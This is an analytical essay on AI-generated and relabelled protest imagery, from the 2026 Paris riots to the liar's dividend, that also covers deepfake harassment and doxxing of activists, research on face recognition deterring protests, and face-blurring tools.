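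Nothing supports that story. Faktenfackel's *Paris* (2026), a German review of several fact-checks, reports that other posts described the woman as a well-known asylum activist and the owner of the shop. The photojournalist who filmed her said that the woman happened to be passing with a friend. She shouted that the looting had nothing to do with the protesters' cause and said nothing about migrants. Nobody has established where the looters came from. As evidence, some posts offered a second photograph of a woman in a "Feed Gaza" shirt, but it showed a British model. Balázs Orbán, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, shared the video with the message that the woman in it was seeing what she had voted for.

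The edit also removed the Londoner from her own protest.

### Satire or false record

People who share such pictures often say they are joking. The White House called its picture a meme, and the social network Gab, whose Twitter account had spread the González fake, called that one satire. The defence has some merit, since mockery of political opponents is old and often cruel, and a cartoonist who draws a politician in tears has no duty to label the drawing. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online would instantly recognise the Levy Armstrong picture as a meme.

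Henry also said that viewers' grandparents might not understand the meme and would ask their families about it because it looks real. He saw this as an advantage because a strong reaction helps a post spread. But he thereby conceded the main objection, that some viewers will take the picture as a record of the arrest. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thinks the word "meme" was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the purpose of this picture much more ambiguous than that of the White House's earlier cartoons.

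A fair test is whether the joke still works when the viewer knows the picture is false. President Trump posted an AI video in which he wears a crown and dumps excrement from a plane onto "No Kings" demonstrators. The video is crude, but viewers don't have to believe it to get the point. The González fake partly passes the test, because a viewer who knows the Constitution was never there can still read the image as a claim about gun control. The London composite fails because its irony depends on the woman having really held the placard. The wrestlers' smiles fail in the same way.

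The White House picture fails too. Viewers who know the tears are false learn only that officials wanted to humiliate Levy Armstrong, and others see her humiliated. A government account also posted it about a real arrest, minutes after a cabinet member had posted the genuine photograph. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that people should be able to trust information from the government because it has a responsibility to be accurate. The White House could still have mocked her with a visible label on the picture.

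The effect of such edits on opinions is less certain. The closest experiment altered a crowd instead of a face. In *Changing History* (2007), the psychologists Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed Italian volunteers either a real photograph of a peaceful march in Rome against the Iraq war or the same photograph with riot police and a masked protester added. Those who saw the altered version rated the march as more violent, recalled more property damage and said they were less inclined to join future protests.

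No published experiment appears to have shown people the same protester with a real and an altered expression and compared their judgments. Lichtman's view that tears can look like guilt is a trial lawyer's opinion. Other viewers might feel sorry for a woman crying in handcuffs.

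## Fabricated protest footage, and real footage dismissed as fake

A fabricated scene can discredit a whole movement, much as an altered photograph discredits one demonstrator, and making it does not require a picture of a real participant. It is also harder to refute. Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed her arrest, but there is no genuine recording of an event that never happened. Fact-checkers have to examine the fake itself, look into the account that first posted it, or compare the scene with the real place.

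Fabricated scenes circulated alongside real footage during the French protests of October 2026. The demonstrations had begun in late September over conditions in schools and grew with anger about the cost of living. On 17 October they escalated into riots in Paris and other cities, and many people filmed the fires, looting and clashes.

### The couple in their underwear

On the evening of 17 October, Dominique Rizet, who comments on police matters for the French news channel BFMTV, told viewers that attackers had robbed an 80-year-old couple in Place de la République and left them almost naked. Thompson, who transcribed the clip, points out that Rizet had only read this in a message from a police source. The live pictures showed barricades and debris but no such couple.

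The same day, an Israeli account on X posted a picture of an elderly man and woman in their underwear. The post, now deleted, placed them near the presidential palace, in a different part of Paris. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers cites a France 24 investigation that found the post was flagged as AI content. The director of the website Infos-Israel.News told the BBC that her team had made the picture with ChatGPT, without a reference photograph.

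People who copied the picture left out the flag. On 18 October an X account called WarMonitor3 wrote that rioters had robbed the couple and made them undress, and that the photo showed police helping them afterwards. Others took the same masked figures for the robbers. One post on X had passed three million views by 19 October, according to figures from the French broadcaster TF1 in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). Israelinfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье* (2026) reports that right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and other countries cited the photo. An Australian man told his followers that the scene was humiliating for the couple and for Western civilisation.

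The maker's admission alone would have exposed the picture, but fact-checkers also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and that OpenAI's tools also add to their images. OpenAI's checking tool confirmed the result. The picture also contained mistakes. Two figures shared one pair of legs, two heads in the background merged, and a bollard on the ground did not look like a Parisian one. Such mistakes are a less reliable sign than the watermark because newer models make fewer of them and a blurred real photograph can seem to contain them.

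None of this shows whether anyone attacked an elderly couple. The Paris prosecutor's office told TF1 on 19 October that it had no information to support the story, and Summers could not confirm it a week later. Rizet's source may have passed on a real call for help, a garbled one or a rumour. The picture made this hearsay look like something a photographer had witnessed. It discredited the protesters more than a picture of a burning car could have, because nobody can explain stripping two pensioners as anger at the government.

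### A cartoon animal among the riot police

The "Pink Panther" pictures showed someone dressed as the cartoon character at the French protests. In one, the Panther stood among people crouching under a water cannon and raised both middle fingers. In others, it smashed a surveillance camera, faced riot police or held a rifle. The posts drew millions of views, according to *真相来了 |“粉红豹”现身法国骚乱现场？* (李, 2026), a Chinese state radio report that relays BBC Verify's findings. BBC Verify traced the pictures to an Instagram account that specialises in AI pictures of cartoon characters in imaginary riots.

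At least three of the images of a Pink Panther protester in France were AI-altered versions of real photographs of other events. Facta's *Questa foto di un manifestante in Francia vestito da “Pantera Rosa”* (2026) traces the picture with the middle fingers to a 2015 protest in Yerevan, Armenia, where the man making the gesture wore no costume. Lead Stories found the other two originals. One showed police in Paris carrying away a man in black while football fans celebrated a victory in May 2025, and the other came from the Greek protests of 2010. Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) also points to garbled text and to an AI watermark in every picture and video it examined.

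Real smoke, shields and crouching bodies from the borrowed photographs made the fakes convincing, but a reverse image search could find the originals. The makers of the fake showing the elderly couple used no photograph, so there was no original to find.

A black-and-white video of the Panther followed on 17 October. Its apparent first publisher wrote on Instagram that it was "a purely artistic and poetic expression" and not directed against the police. Two days later an X account used the video and some of the stills to announce the Panther "who stole the whole spotlight in recent Paris riots". As with the couple, the false claim arose when someone reposted the images.

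Most people probably shared the Panther because it was funny. It may also have promoted the protests a little, since a pink cat facing a line of shields makes the police look absurd. Real demonstrators use costumes for the same purpose. BBC Verify noted genuine footage of French protesters dressed as Captain America and Superman, and in October 2025 people in inflatable frog suits gathered outside the immigration office in Portland, Oregon, partly to mock the claim that the city was a war zone. The picture with a rifle is less funny, though, and anyone who wanted to call the protesters dangerous could have used it.

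AI-generated pictures can promote a movement without deceiving anyone. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) examines the Bluebird movement in Taiwan, whose supporters shared a picture of a half-bird, half-deer creature. In Mandarin, "blue bird, winter deer" sounds like the name of the street where the first demonstration took place. Nobody could mistake the picture for a photograph, and it served as a symbol of the movement. According to the study, people can also use such images to attack.

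### Giving the protests another cause

Some of the French fakes changed what the protesters seemed to want. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) found a watermark and visual glitches in a picture of a crowd with fireworks. A video with more than six million views on X claimed to show "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags from the Eiffel Tower. Lee and Summers report in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that Meta's detection tool identified it as AI-made. The people on the top platform were too large, and the pole above them did not match the real one. Activists had unfurled a smaller Palestinian flag on the first floor in May 2026, which may have made the video easier to believe.

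Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had linked the unrest to immigration and Islamism. There is no evidence that either relied on these fakes. But anyone who accepted their explanation could find apparent proof of it online, where the fakes made demonstrators who had marched for school funding appear to support a different cause.

Another fabricated image made a protest movement about education look stupid by showing a girl with a placard full of spelling mistakes. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* that the girl never marched. Accounts with large followings were mixing fabricated and retouched pictures with real ones, and elected politicians and a police union shared some of them without checking.

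Relabelled footage misled viewers in similar ways without AI. A clip captioned "Mass Looting Amid Protests in France!" showed thieves emptying a Nike shop in Los Angeles in November 2023. People presented a video of street sellers in Madrid as a market for goods looted in France, though its author had posted it five days before the riots began. Footage of demonstrators storming the Paris stock exchange actually dated from an April 2023 protest over pensions. Relabelling can also make a movement look better, as when someone passed off Serbian protest footage as a rally for the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte.

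BBC's *False posts about French riots spread online* reports that, during the riots of July 2023, people shared a still from a French film as a photograph of young men driving a stolen police van. BOOM's *Dystopian photo of Eiffel Tower amid riots in France is AI generated* (2023) examines an invented scene. A reverse image search found no earlier copy, so BOOM relied on detectors and visible mistakes. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a Swiss defence study, counts the lack of an earlier copy among the advantages of generated images for propagandists, who no longer have to reuse old material that someone might recognise.

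Fake pictures of a protest can also circulate when plenty of real ones are available. Between 110,000 and 150,000 people joined the right-wing "Unite the Kingdom" march in London in September 2025. According to Annie Lab (2025), Lead Stories concluded that one picture of the march shared online was AI-generated.

### Fakes of American protests

When protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles in June 2025, much of the false material was old. Senator Ted Cruz reposted a video of burning police cars that dated from 2020. A photograph of pallets of bricks, supposedly left near immigration offices for rioters to throw, came from a building supplier in Malaysia. Both made the violence look more widespread or better organised than it was.

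The best-known AI-generated video of those protests featured a soldier called Bob recording a cheerful video diary of his National Guard duty. In one clip, he complained that protesters were throwing balloons full of oil. The video reportedly got nearly a million views on TikTok. Its tone was comic, but the soldier, the street and the attack were all invented, and viewers who missed the joke were left believing that protesters had assaulted troops.

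By January 2026 the tools had improved, and the anti-ICE fakes that Carrasco described could help either side. The fake pictures of violent Trump supporters and of the Portsmouth protest show that right-wing crowds are also targets. Trump's video about the "No Kings" marches was open mockery rather than fake footage meant to pass as real.

### What a false scene does to support

The best evidence on how violent scenes affect a movement concerns real protests or written accounts of them. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on extreme protest actions, meaning those that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. These included blocking a motorway and vandalising property. Participants who learned of more extreme actions supported the movement less than those who learned of milder ones. In five of the six experiments,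 they also supported its central cause less.

This held for movements on both the left and the right, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion protests, and depended little on participants' prior views. The researchers attribute this to people judging the actions immoral, feeling less connected to the activists and no longer identifying with them. The dilemma in the title is that extreme actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions, so a movement that avoids them may go unnoticed.

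A fabricated riot gives a movement the disadvantages of a real one without the leverage, and its supporters never chose it. Viewers who believe the picture will probably react as they would to a real riot. The Italian experiment is consistent with this, because adding riot police and a masked man to a photograph of the Rome march made people less willing to join future protests.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that violent protests can change how people vote. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the United States in the 1960s moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Those protests were real and newspapers and television covered them for years, so one false picture seen for a few seconds must have a far smaller effect.

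No published experiment seems to have shown people AI-generated protest scenes and then measured their support for the movement. Meier found little research on how persuasive AI-generated images are, but does report that even implausible deepfakes of a political candidate made the candidate seem less legitimate. If the same is true of crowds, a fake image could do harm even if nobody believed it. However, an insult may damage a named person's reputation more easily than a crowd's.

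The effect of the fakes may have been smaller than the one Feinberg and colleagues found. Their participants learned about a movement from one account, whereas people following the French riots saw the fakes among genuine recordings of looting, some of which also drew millions of views. A viewer who had already watched real rioters throw stones at police vehicles may have had little sympathy left. Many of those who shared the couple's picture were presumably already hostile. View counts also include people who recognised the fake or saw it only in a debunking.

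The risk is probably greatest for a peaceful march that few people saw in person. The fabricated scene may be the only violence on record, and it sways viewers who have not yet decided whether the march was violent.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people deny real events. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend* in 2019. For example, a police force accused of beating a demonstrator can respond by making viewers doubt the video, without having to produce a competing one.

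On 21 October, in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images of the French riots had shown events that never happened. That was true of at least the Eiffel Tower flags. Popular AI (2026), citing an Associated Press report, notes in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not say which images he meant or how he knew. Nothing shows that he was dismissing real footage, but an accusation that names no picture can be used against any picture, including one of a real fire or a real police beating. Popular AI sensibly proposes that officials name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and publish a correction if the claim proves wrong.

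The most thorough test of the liar's dividend is *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about a real political scandal. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a hypothetical response from the politician or no response. In some responses, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally round. For comparison, other responses were apologies.

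Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, even among people from the other party. The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video. They did not lower participants' trust in the media generally, so the damage seems to have been limited to the story in question.

These results do not justify concluding that calling protest footage fake will usually fail, though they may seem to because people learn about protests largely through video.

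The experiments tested scandals about politicians, not protests, and they predate the generators that can now produce convincing footage of a riot from a text prompt. A viewer in 2026 has better reason to doubt a video than the participants had. Viewers may also recognise a politician's face and voice, but they rarely know anyone in a crowd. But dozens of people usually film the same march, so anyone who claims the footage is fake has to explain all their recordings.

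### Real footage called old or invented

In the cases from American protests, the doubt often came from a chatbot. In June 2025 Governor Newsom posted genuine photographs, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published, of National Guard soldiers sleeping on the floor in Los Angeles. WIRED reported that Grok told some users the photographs probably came from Afghanistan in 2021, and that ChatGPT gave another user a similar answer.

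The news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of the Boston crowd at the "No Kings" marches of 18 October 2025. The footage was current, but Grok reportedly dated it to 2017 in answers to users. Opponents of the marches then accused the channel of passing off old footage as new. The wrong answer sounded plausible because a large demonstration had also filled the centre of Boston in 2017, and because broadcasters and politicians sometimes share old footage by mistake.

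Dismissing real footage as old may work better than dismissing it as AI-generated. The accuser doesn't have to explain why the video looks real, and can admit that the crowd existed while denying that it gathered on this occasion. Every genuine case of relabelling, such as the video of the Paris stock exchange, makes the next false accusation more believable. Fact-checkers can expose both relabelling and false accusations by finding the earliest copy of the footage, or by matching the weather, placards and building works to the date.

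The Boston and Los Angeles cases do not neatly fit the experiments of Schiff and colleagues. The person who gained from the error did not make the first denial, and Grok was not facing a scandal. Users may trust a chatbot more than a politician because it has no scandal to escape, but no study appears to have measured whether they do when the subject is a protest.

On 29 December 2025, early in a wave of protests that spread across Iran, a man sat down on a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorcycles. People abroad compared him with the man who stood before the tanks in Beijing in 1989. Many of them shared a still taken from a video of the moment, which someone had sharpened with an AI tool. Supporters of the government reportedly cited the traces of AI in the still to claim that the whole scene was fabricated.

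The authorities cut most of the country's internet access on 8 January 2026. After that, few people could upload a second video of the same street, which was the best protection against false claims that real footage was fake. A viewer abroad might have only one compressed clip, which an official had called fake, and no witness to ask.

### How enhancement makes a real picture look false

The still from Tehran shows how someone with good intentions can damage good evidence. A frame from a distant phone camera is small and blurred. An enhancement tool used to make it clearer for others can turn faces waxy, make the writing on a uniform meaningless, or add a finger to a hand. The same kinds of errors exposed the picture of the elderly couple.

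A sceptic who points out traces of AI in an enhanced photo of a real protest is right that AI altered the image but wrong to conclude that the protest was fabricated. Detection tools can reinforce this mistake because they look for signs that an AI model produced the pixels, and in an enhanced photo a model did. An invisible watermark can likewise show that someone used a particular company's tool, but not whether they used it to invent a scene or to sharpen a real one.

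Senator Dick Durbin made a similar mistake in the US Senate in January 2026, when he displayed an AI-enhanced still of the killing of Alex Pretti that showed one of the agents without a head. Several people had filmed the killing, so the error could not cast doubt on it for long. Such doubt would be harder to dispel if only one person had filmed a demonstrator being beaten.

When fakes are rare, even a good detector will flag many real pictures as fake. Suppose that one in every 100 pictures from a protest is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 2% of the real pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, it will flag 95 fakes and 198 real ones, so about two thirds of the pictures it flags will be real. That share will be higher if people have enhanced many of the real pictures before posting them.

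Publishing the original frame, even if its quality is poor, avoids most of this trouble. If it appears beside the enhanced version and both are labeled, viewers can see that the man, the road and the motorcycles were there before any model altered the image.

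## Harassment of people who are identified or faked

A picture of a demonstrator, whether real, altered or fabricated, can lead to abuse for months after the march. Several people usually contribute. One posts the face with a name, others add an employer or address, and others send messages or threats. Most never see the whole effect, so a campaign can grow without anyone planning it.

The Chinese artist known as Teacher Li, who lives in Italy, went through these stages quickly. In November 2022 he was posting videos of protests against covid restrictions that people in China had sent him. According to ARTICLE 19's *China*, anonymous accounts on X published his home address and pictures of his passport on 28 November, and some sent him death threats. The same day, state security officials visited his parents in his home town. The visits continued for a couple of weeks, and authorities threatened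 to block his parents' pensions unless he deleted his account. The following April he found his Chinese bank accounts frozen. Comparing faces cannot produce a picture of a passport, so whoever posted the pictures probably had help from someone with access to his papers.

Each new detail gives hostile people another way to reach the victim. A name lets them send messages, and an employer's name lets them threaten the victim's job, as happened to the New York marcher. An address exposes the victim to letters, visits and swatting, which is making a false emergency call to send armed police there. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that people now clone voices and manipulate images to make such calls more convincing. People whom a crowd misidentifies, such as Christi Hill, face the same harassment as those it names correctly.

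### Kenya's young protesters

One of the most detailed accounts of such abuse comes from Kenya. In June 2024 young Kenyans used TikTok and X to organise protests against a bill that would have raised taxes on food, transport and other essentials. On 25 June protesters entered parliament, and police and soldiers shot several people dead. Thousands marched again a year later. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (November 2025) estimates that security forces have killed 128 people, forcibly disappeared 83 and arbitrarily arrested at least 3,000 since the protests began.

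Amnesty interviewed 31 activists aged 18 to 28 who had taken part in the 2024 protests, and seven older activists. It also collected posts from X and mapped the accounts that took part in coordinated campaigns. Nine of the 31 said they had received violent threats in private messages during the protests. One sender messaged a 27-year-old woman in Mombasa with her child's name, age, class and school bus number plate, and promised to "take care of this child" if she carried on. She moved the child to another school.

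Young women described sexual insults, doxxing and pornographic pictures with their faces added. A 22-year-old in Nairobi said that after a woman posts something critical, she may wake up to find her face on a naked body. Some of these pictures were made with ordinary photo-editing and others with generative AI. The activists described fakes of themselves and of other women, so some descriptions may refer to the same picture. Women in a discussion group in Kisumu also worried that someone might photograph them in swimwear on a beach and use the real pictures to shame them.

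Other fakes were used to attack the whole movement. In July 2024, accounts on X posted AI-generated images of same-sex couples kissing at the protests and claimed that gay and transgender people were behind the demonstrations. Gay sex is a crime in Kenya, so the accusation could put people who appeared in real protest photographs at greater risk.

A man Amnesty calls John said he belonged to a network of about 20 people who organised on WhatsApp and were paid to push the government's messages on X. They tried to reach the day's top five trends and, during large protests, invented hashtags to drown out the protesters' own. This cost 25,000 to 50,000 Kenyan shillings a day, or about $190 to $390. If the members shared the money equally, each earned roughly $10 to $20 a day.

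Hanifa Adan, who raised money for injured protesters and bereaved families, was a frequent target. In April 2025 she appeared in a BBC documentary that used protesters' own footage to identify members of the security forces involved in the shootings. A network of accounts then posted near-identical messages within minutes of each other, calling Adan and others "toxic activists". The accounts also shared pictures of a snake in a headscarf. The campaign drew more than 360,000 views. Some of the accounts advertised in their profiles that they were for hire.

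Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, denied that the state was responsible. He said the government "does not sanction harassment, or violence against any citizen" and that officers who break the law are individually responsible, according to BBC's *Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters, Amnesty says*.

A participant's account, public advertisements and the timing of the posts are good evidence that somebody paid for these campaigns, but the evidence about who paid is weaker. Amnesty found that the same accounts promoted both pro-government and anti-protest hashtags, and inferred that they probably had a single government client. But John also worked for other political and commercial clients, and a politician or a rich supporter could have ordered the same posts without the government's approval. The private threats are even harder to trace, although one came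 from a man whose TikTok profile described him as a police officer.

### What 31 interviews can show

Nine of the 31 activists Amnesty picked (29%) received violent threats. The share among ordinary marchers is probably much lower, because these activists, some of them prominent online, attract more attention than someone who marched once and posted nothing. Even if Amnesty had picked the 31 at random from all young Kenyan protesters, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 16% and 47%.

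The sample may also miss some of the worst cases. It excludes people the security forces killed, and people who have gone into hiding or given up activism are less likely to talk to a researcher.

It is also hard to tell from interviews which effects come from online abuse and which from other dangers. All 31 interviewees said they had changed what they posted, but police were abducting activists during the same months. A children's rights campaigner whom Amnesty calls Monica mentioned both the abductions and the online harassment when explaining why young activists no longer post freely.

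The interviews are better evidence of how the abuse works than of how common it is. Activists in three cities described similar threats and insults, and the posts on X that Amnesty collected support part of what they said. Measuring how common the abuse is would require a random survey of protesters.

### Sexual fakes of Chinese dissidents

Critics of the Chinese government who live abroad have faced similar fakes. In December 2025 two exiled Hong Kong activists, Carmen Lau in Britain and Ted Hui in Australia, revealed that anonymous people were distributing sexually explicit deepfakes of them and their families. Both face arrest warrants under Hong Kong's national security law.

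Lau's neighbours had received letters earlier that year urging them to turn her in to the Chinese embassy, according to a Hong Kong Free Press report in AI Incident Database's *Hong Kong activist ‘terrified’ as sexually explicit deepfake images sent to UK* (2025). The later letters, which contained sexual images, were posted from Macau to former neighbours, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF, 2025). Few people can have seen the images, but those who did knew her.

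Lau believes that China was behind the letters. Police in Britain and Australia could not trace the origin of the images, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment of Chinese Critics Abroad* (2025). After Lau spoke out, a spokesperson for Beijing said it was "legitimate and reasonable" to pursue fugitives, which neither admits nor denies that China sent the images.

Apple Peiqing Ni, who founded a group of Chinese dissidents in Britain, became a target in 2026 after she promoted an event to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. The *Digital Rights Report* (HRIC, 2026), a monthly review by Human Rights in China, says that posts on X repeatedly tagged her and contained AI-generated images portraying her as a promiscuous drug addict. Other posts celebrated a false story that she had been violently attacked in London (HRF, 2026).

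Ni went to the police, who told her she could only report the posts to X. X's automated systems found that the posts did not break its rules, but the company suspended the account after the Guardian, which was reporting on the case, asked X's press office about it. The posts had not changed, so the first decision was probably a mistake, and a victim without a newspaper's help might never have got it corrected.

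HRF describes the account as a pro-regime bot but says only that it "is believed" to have led the attacks. Laura Harth of the campaign group Safeguard Defenders was more definite in blaming the pornographic fakes of herself on Spamouflage, an influence network linked to China's public security system. She said the attribution had existed for years and that governments lacked only the political will to act on it.

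Spamouflage often fails to reach the public. HRIC reports that during the 2026 Tibetan exile elections, it used 90 Facebook accounts and 13 Instagram profiles to attack the re-elected leader and drew almost no response from real users. A picture that few people see can still be used to harass someone, because tagging the victim brings it to their attention.

### Caitlin Roper and the blue dress

Harassers targeted Caitlin Roper over a campaign rather than for attending a protest. She works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group that was trying to shut down violent video games glorifying rape, incest and sexual torture. From mid-2025, she and her colleagues received a flood of abuse, mostly on X, including AI-generated images and videos that showed Roper dying violently.

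Some of the videos showed Roper in a blue floral dress that she owns. An Australian newspaper had published a photograph of her in it a few years earlier. "It's these weird little details that make it feel more real", she told The New York Times. Roper knew that the scenes were false, but they frightened her because they suggested that someone had studied her and wanted her dead.

Hany Farid told the paper that AI tools used to need many photographs to imitate a real person, but now need only a single profile picture. A demonstrator who appears in one news photograph could therefore be imitated too. Some of Roper's harassers also claimed to have used Grok to research how to find the women at home and in local cafes. They may have been boasting, but a picture of a woman's death is more threatening if the sender may know where to find her.

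X took down some of the images and accounts but repeatedly told Roper that other posts showing her violent death did not break its rules. It also recommended one harasser's account to her. When she posted some of the images herself to show what was happening, X temporarily locked her account, saying she had breached its policy on gratuitous gore.

### Homes, jobs and friends

Five of the Kenyan activists received threatening phone calls in June and July 2024, and three of them left home for days or weeks. They believed the callers were police officers or had links to the security services. Their fear was reasonable, since two of the people Amnesty interviewed were abducted after being warned by phone that they might be. Another activist's landlord asked her to move out. At least three said friends or contacts had distanced themselves for fear of becoming targets too.

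Adan quit her job in 2024 because the constant attacks had overwhelmed her. She continued her activism, although she said the abuse "took away who I was". Another woman left Instagram. Many others stayed online but avoided certain subjects or softened their language.

None of the interviewees saw the police as a realistic source of help, because many thought state officials were behind the abuse. One woman who had reported both physical and online violence said nothing happened. Volunteers at a feminist centre in Nairobi had some success answering abusive comments with facts and asking supporters to join in, but one said reading the comments could still be "overwhelming".

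### Does the fear of exposure keep people at home?

People who say they would avoid a protest may still go, and others may stay away without telling anyone. Evidence on deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether researchers asked people about their behaviour or observed it.

The broadest set of personal accounts comes from a United Nations study by Gina Romero, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries. Some had censored themselves, avoided certain assemblies or stopped using social media. Others kept working but used encrypted messages, milder language or less visible methods. All had already been targets of digital surveillance,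 and the study averaged fewer than two people per country, so it cannot show what share of the public stays away from protests.

According to the study, surveillance rarely causes harm through a single tool. To an activist, a camera at a march, spyware on a phone and an informer in a chat group are all part of the same threat. In Romero's *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, the rapporteur asks governments and companies to assess these systems together and to take precautions before the harm is certain. Assessing them together fits what activists describe, but it makes the effect of face recognition alone very hard to measure.

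Surveys of the general public mostly record intentions, which people may not act on. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. Those events could include concerts as well as marches.

Experiments can measure behaviour, but usually only within a questionnaire. In Kazakhstan in November 2023, researchers randomly assigned 5,025 survey participants to three groups. They reminded one group that the government monitors people, promised another privacy and gave the third neither message. The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, and the promise of privacy had no effect. Marching in public is much riskier than answering a survey question, so the effect on protest could be much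 larger. It could also be smaller, because people who are ready to march have usually accepted some risk already.

The best evidence on actual protests comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compares local unrest in China with police purchases of face recognition. Its data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police buy more face recognition after unrest, so the places with the most software may also have the most unrest, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

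Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and police purchases of software do not affect the weather. Such weather led to less unrest in areas where the police had already bought more face recognition. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, which counts against the explanation that technologically advanced areas are calmer anyway. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

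*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, separates the effect of cameras from that of face recognition. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, and some protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away.

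Face recognition is correlated with fewer protests, but this doesn't prove that it reduces them. Cities often buy the software after unrest, which would tend to hide such a correlation. But cities that buy it may also police protests more harshly in other ways, and this could explain the lower number of protests.

Neither Chinese study shows that people stayed at home out of fear. The data don't distinguish people who were too frightened to protest from people who were in police custody. The 2026 study suggests that face recognition works mainly by helping the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* likewise says that Moscow police reportedly use it to arrest people who might be on their way to a demonstration.

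The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* also come from a database built from news reports. If police break up a gathering early or censors keep it out of the news, the count falls even though people turned out.

There is even less evidence on the private exposure of protesters. No published study appears to have compared the later attendance of protesters whose names strangers posted with that of similar protesters who were not named. Such a study would be difficult because opponents often name the most committed protesters. The Kenyan crowds returned in June 2025 after a year of threats and abductions, but nobody knows how many of the 2024 marchers stayed away.

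People may also keep protesting but take more care not to be recognised. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests* describes students on university campuses who cover their faces with keffiyehs and masks because of the cameras around them. In a count of protesters, these students would appear undeterred, although they no longer feel safe showing their faces.

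## Hiding faces before a picture is published

Before publishing a picture, photographers and organisers can blur or cover each face, swap it for a synthetic one, "cloak" it with small changes meant to mislead face recognition, or replace the whole photograph with an artificial one. These methods protect people only in the pictures their users publish, whereas a mask protects its wearer in every picture anyone takes.

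| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or covering | The face, for human viewers and software | Body, clothes, companions and place; a light blur also leaves traces of the face |
| Synthetic face | Most of what makes the face recognisable | Expression, pose, clothes and place |
| Cloaking | Some matches in a face search | A face that any acquaintance would recognise |
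| Synthetic picture | The real people and the real place | The type of scene, and possibly traces of the photographs that trained the model |

None of these helps if somebody else publishes an untouched picture of the same moment.

### The argument over masks

The main argument for masks is that they work even when whoever controls the camera is hostile. People who fear reprisals, such as exiled dissidents, may stay at home if they have to show their faces. Supporters of mask bans reply that masks also help violent people get away, and that masked crowds can frighten people who will never be able to identify who threatened them. Several American states passed anti-mask laws in the twentieth century because of the Ku Klux Klan, whose hoods frightened people and helped violent members escape. Opponents answer that police can already arrest a masked person for a crime, and that a ban also exposes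 people who have committed no crime. But police often can't make an arrest on the spot, and a mask makes the culprit much harder to find later. Many people who defend masked marchers want immigration agents to show their faces, usually on the grounds that agents use force on the public's behalf and must answer for it. Many who defend masked agents want marchers to show their faces, and usually argue that agents and their families face doxxing too.

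### Blurring, and the faces it misses

On 18 July 2012, YouTube launched a tool that blurs every face in a video. The announcement, *Face blurring* (YouTube, 2012), gave protest footage as its first example. On 3 June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death, Signal launched a blur tool for photographs. The launch post, *Blur tools for Signal* (moxie0, 2020), expressed support for the marchers. Verdict reported that the software finds faces automatically and that users can blur any it misses. All of this happens on the phone, so Signal's servers don't receive the unblurred picture for processing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommended hiding protesters' identities because police monitor social media and employers may retaliate. Both tools were still available in 2025, YouTube's as part of YouTube Studio, where uploaders edit their videos.

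YouTube's tool works on a video the user has already uploaded, which creates other risks. WITNESS's *Tips for activists using the YouTube face blur tool* (2012), a guide from a human rights group that specialises in video, warned that a username or internet address might lead to the uploader, and from there to the people in the video. YouTube deleted the unblurred original by default. Users who kept it there risked police obtaining it with a subpoena.

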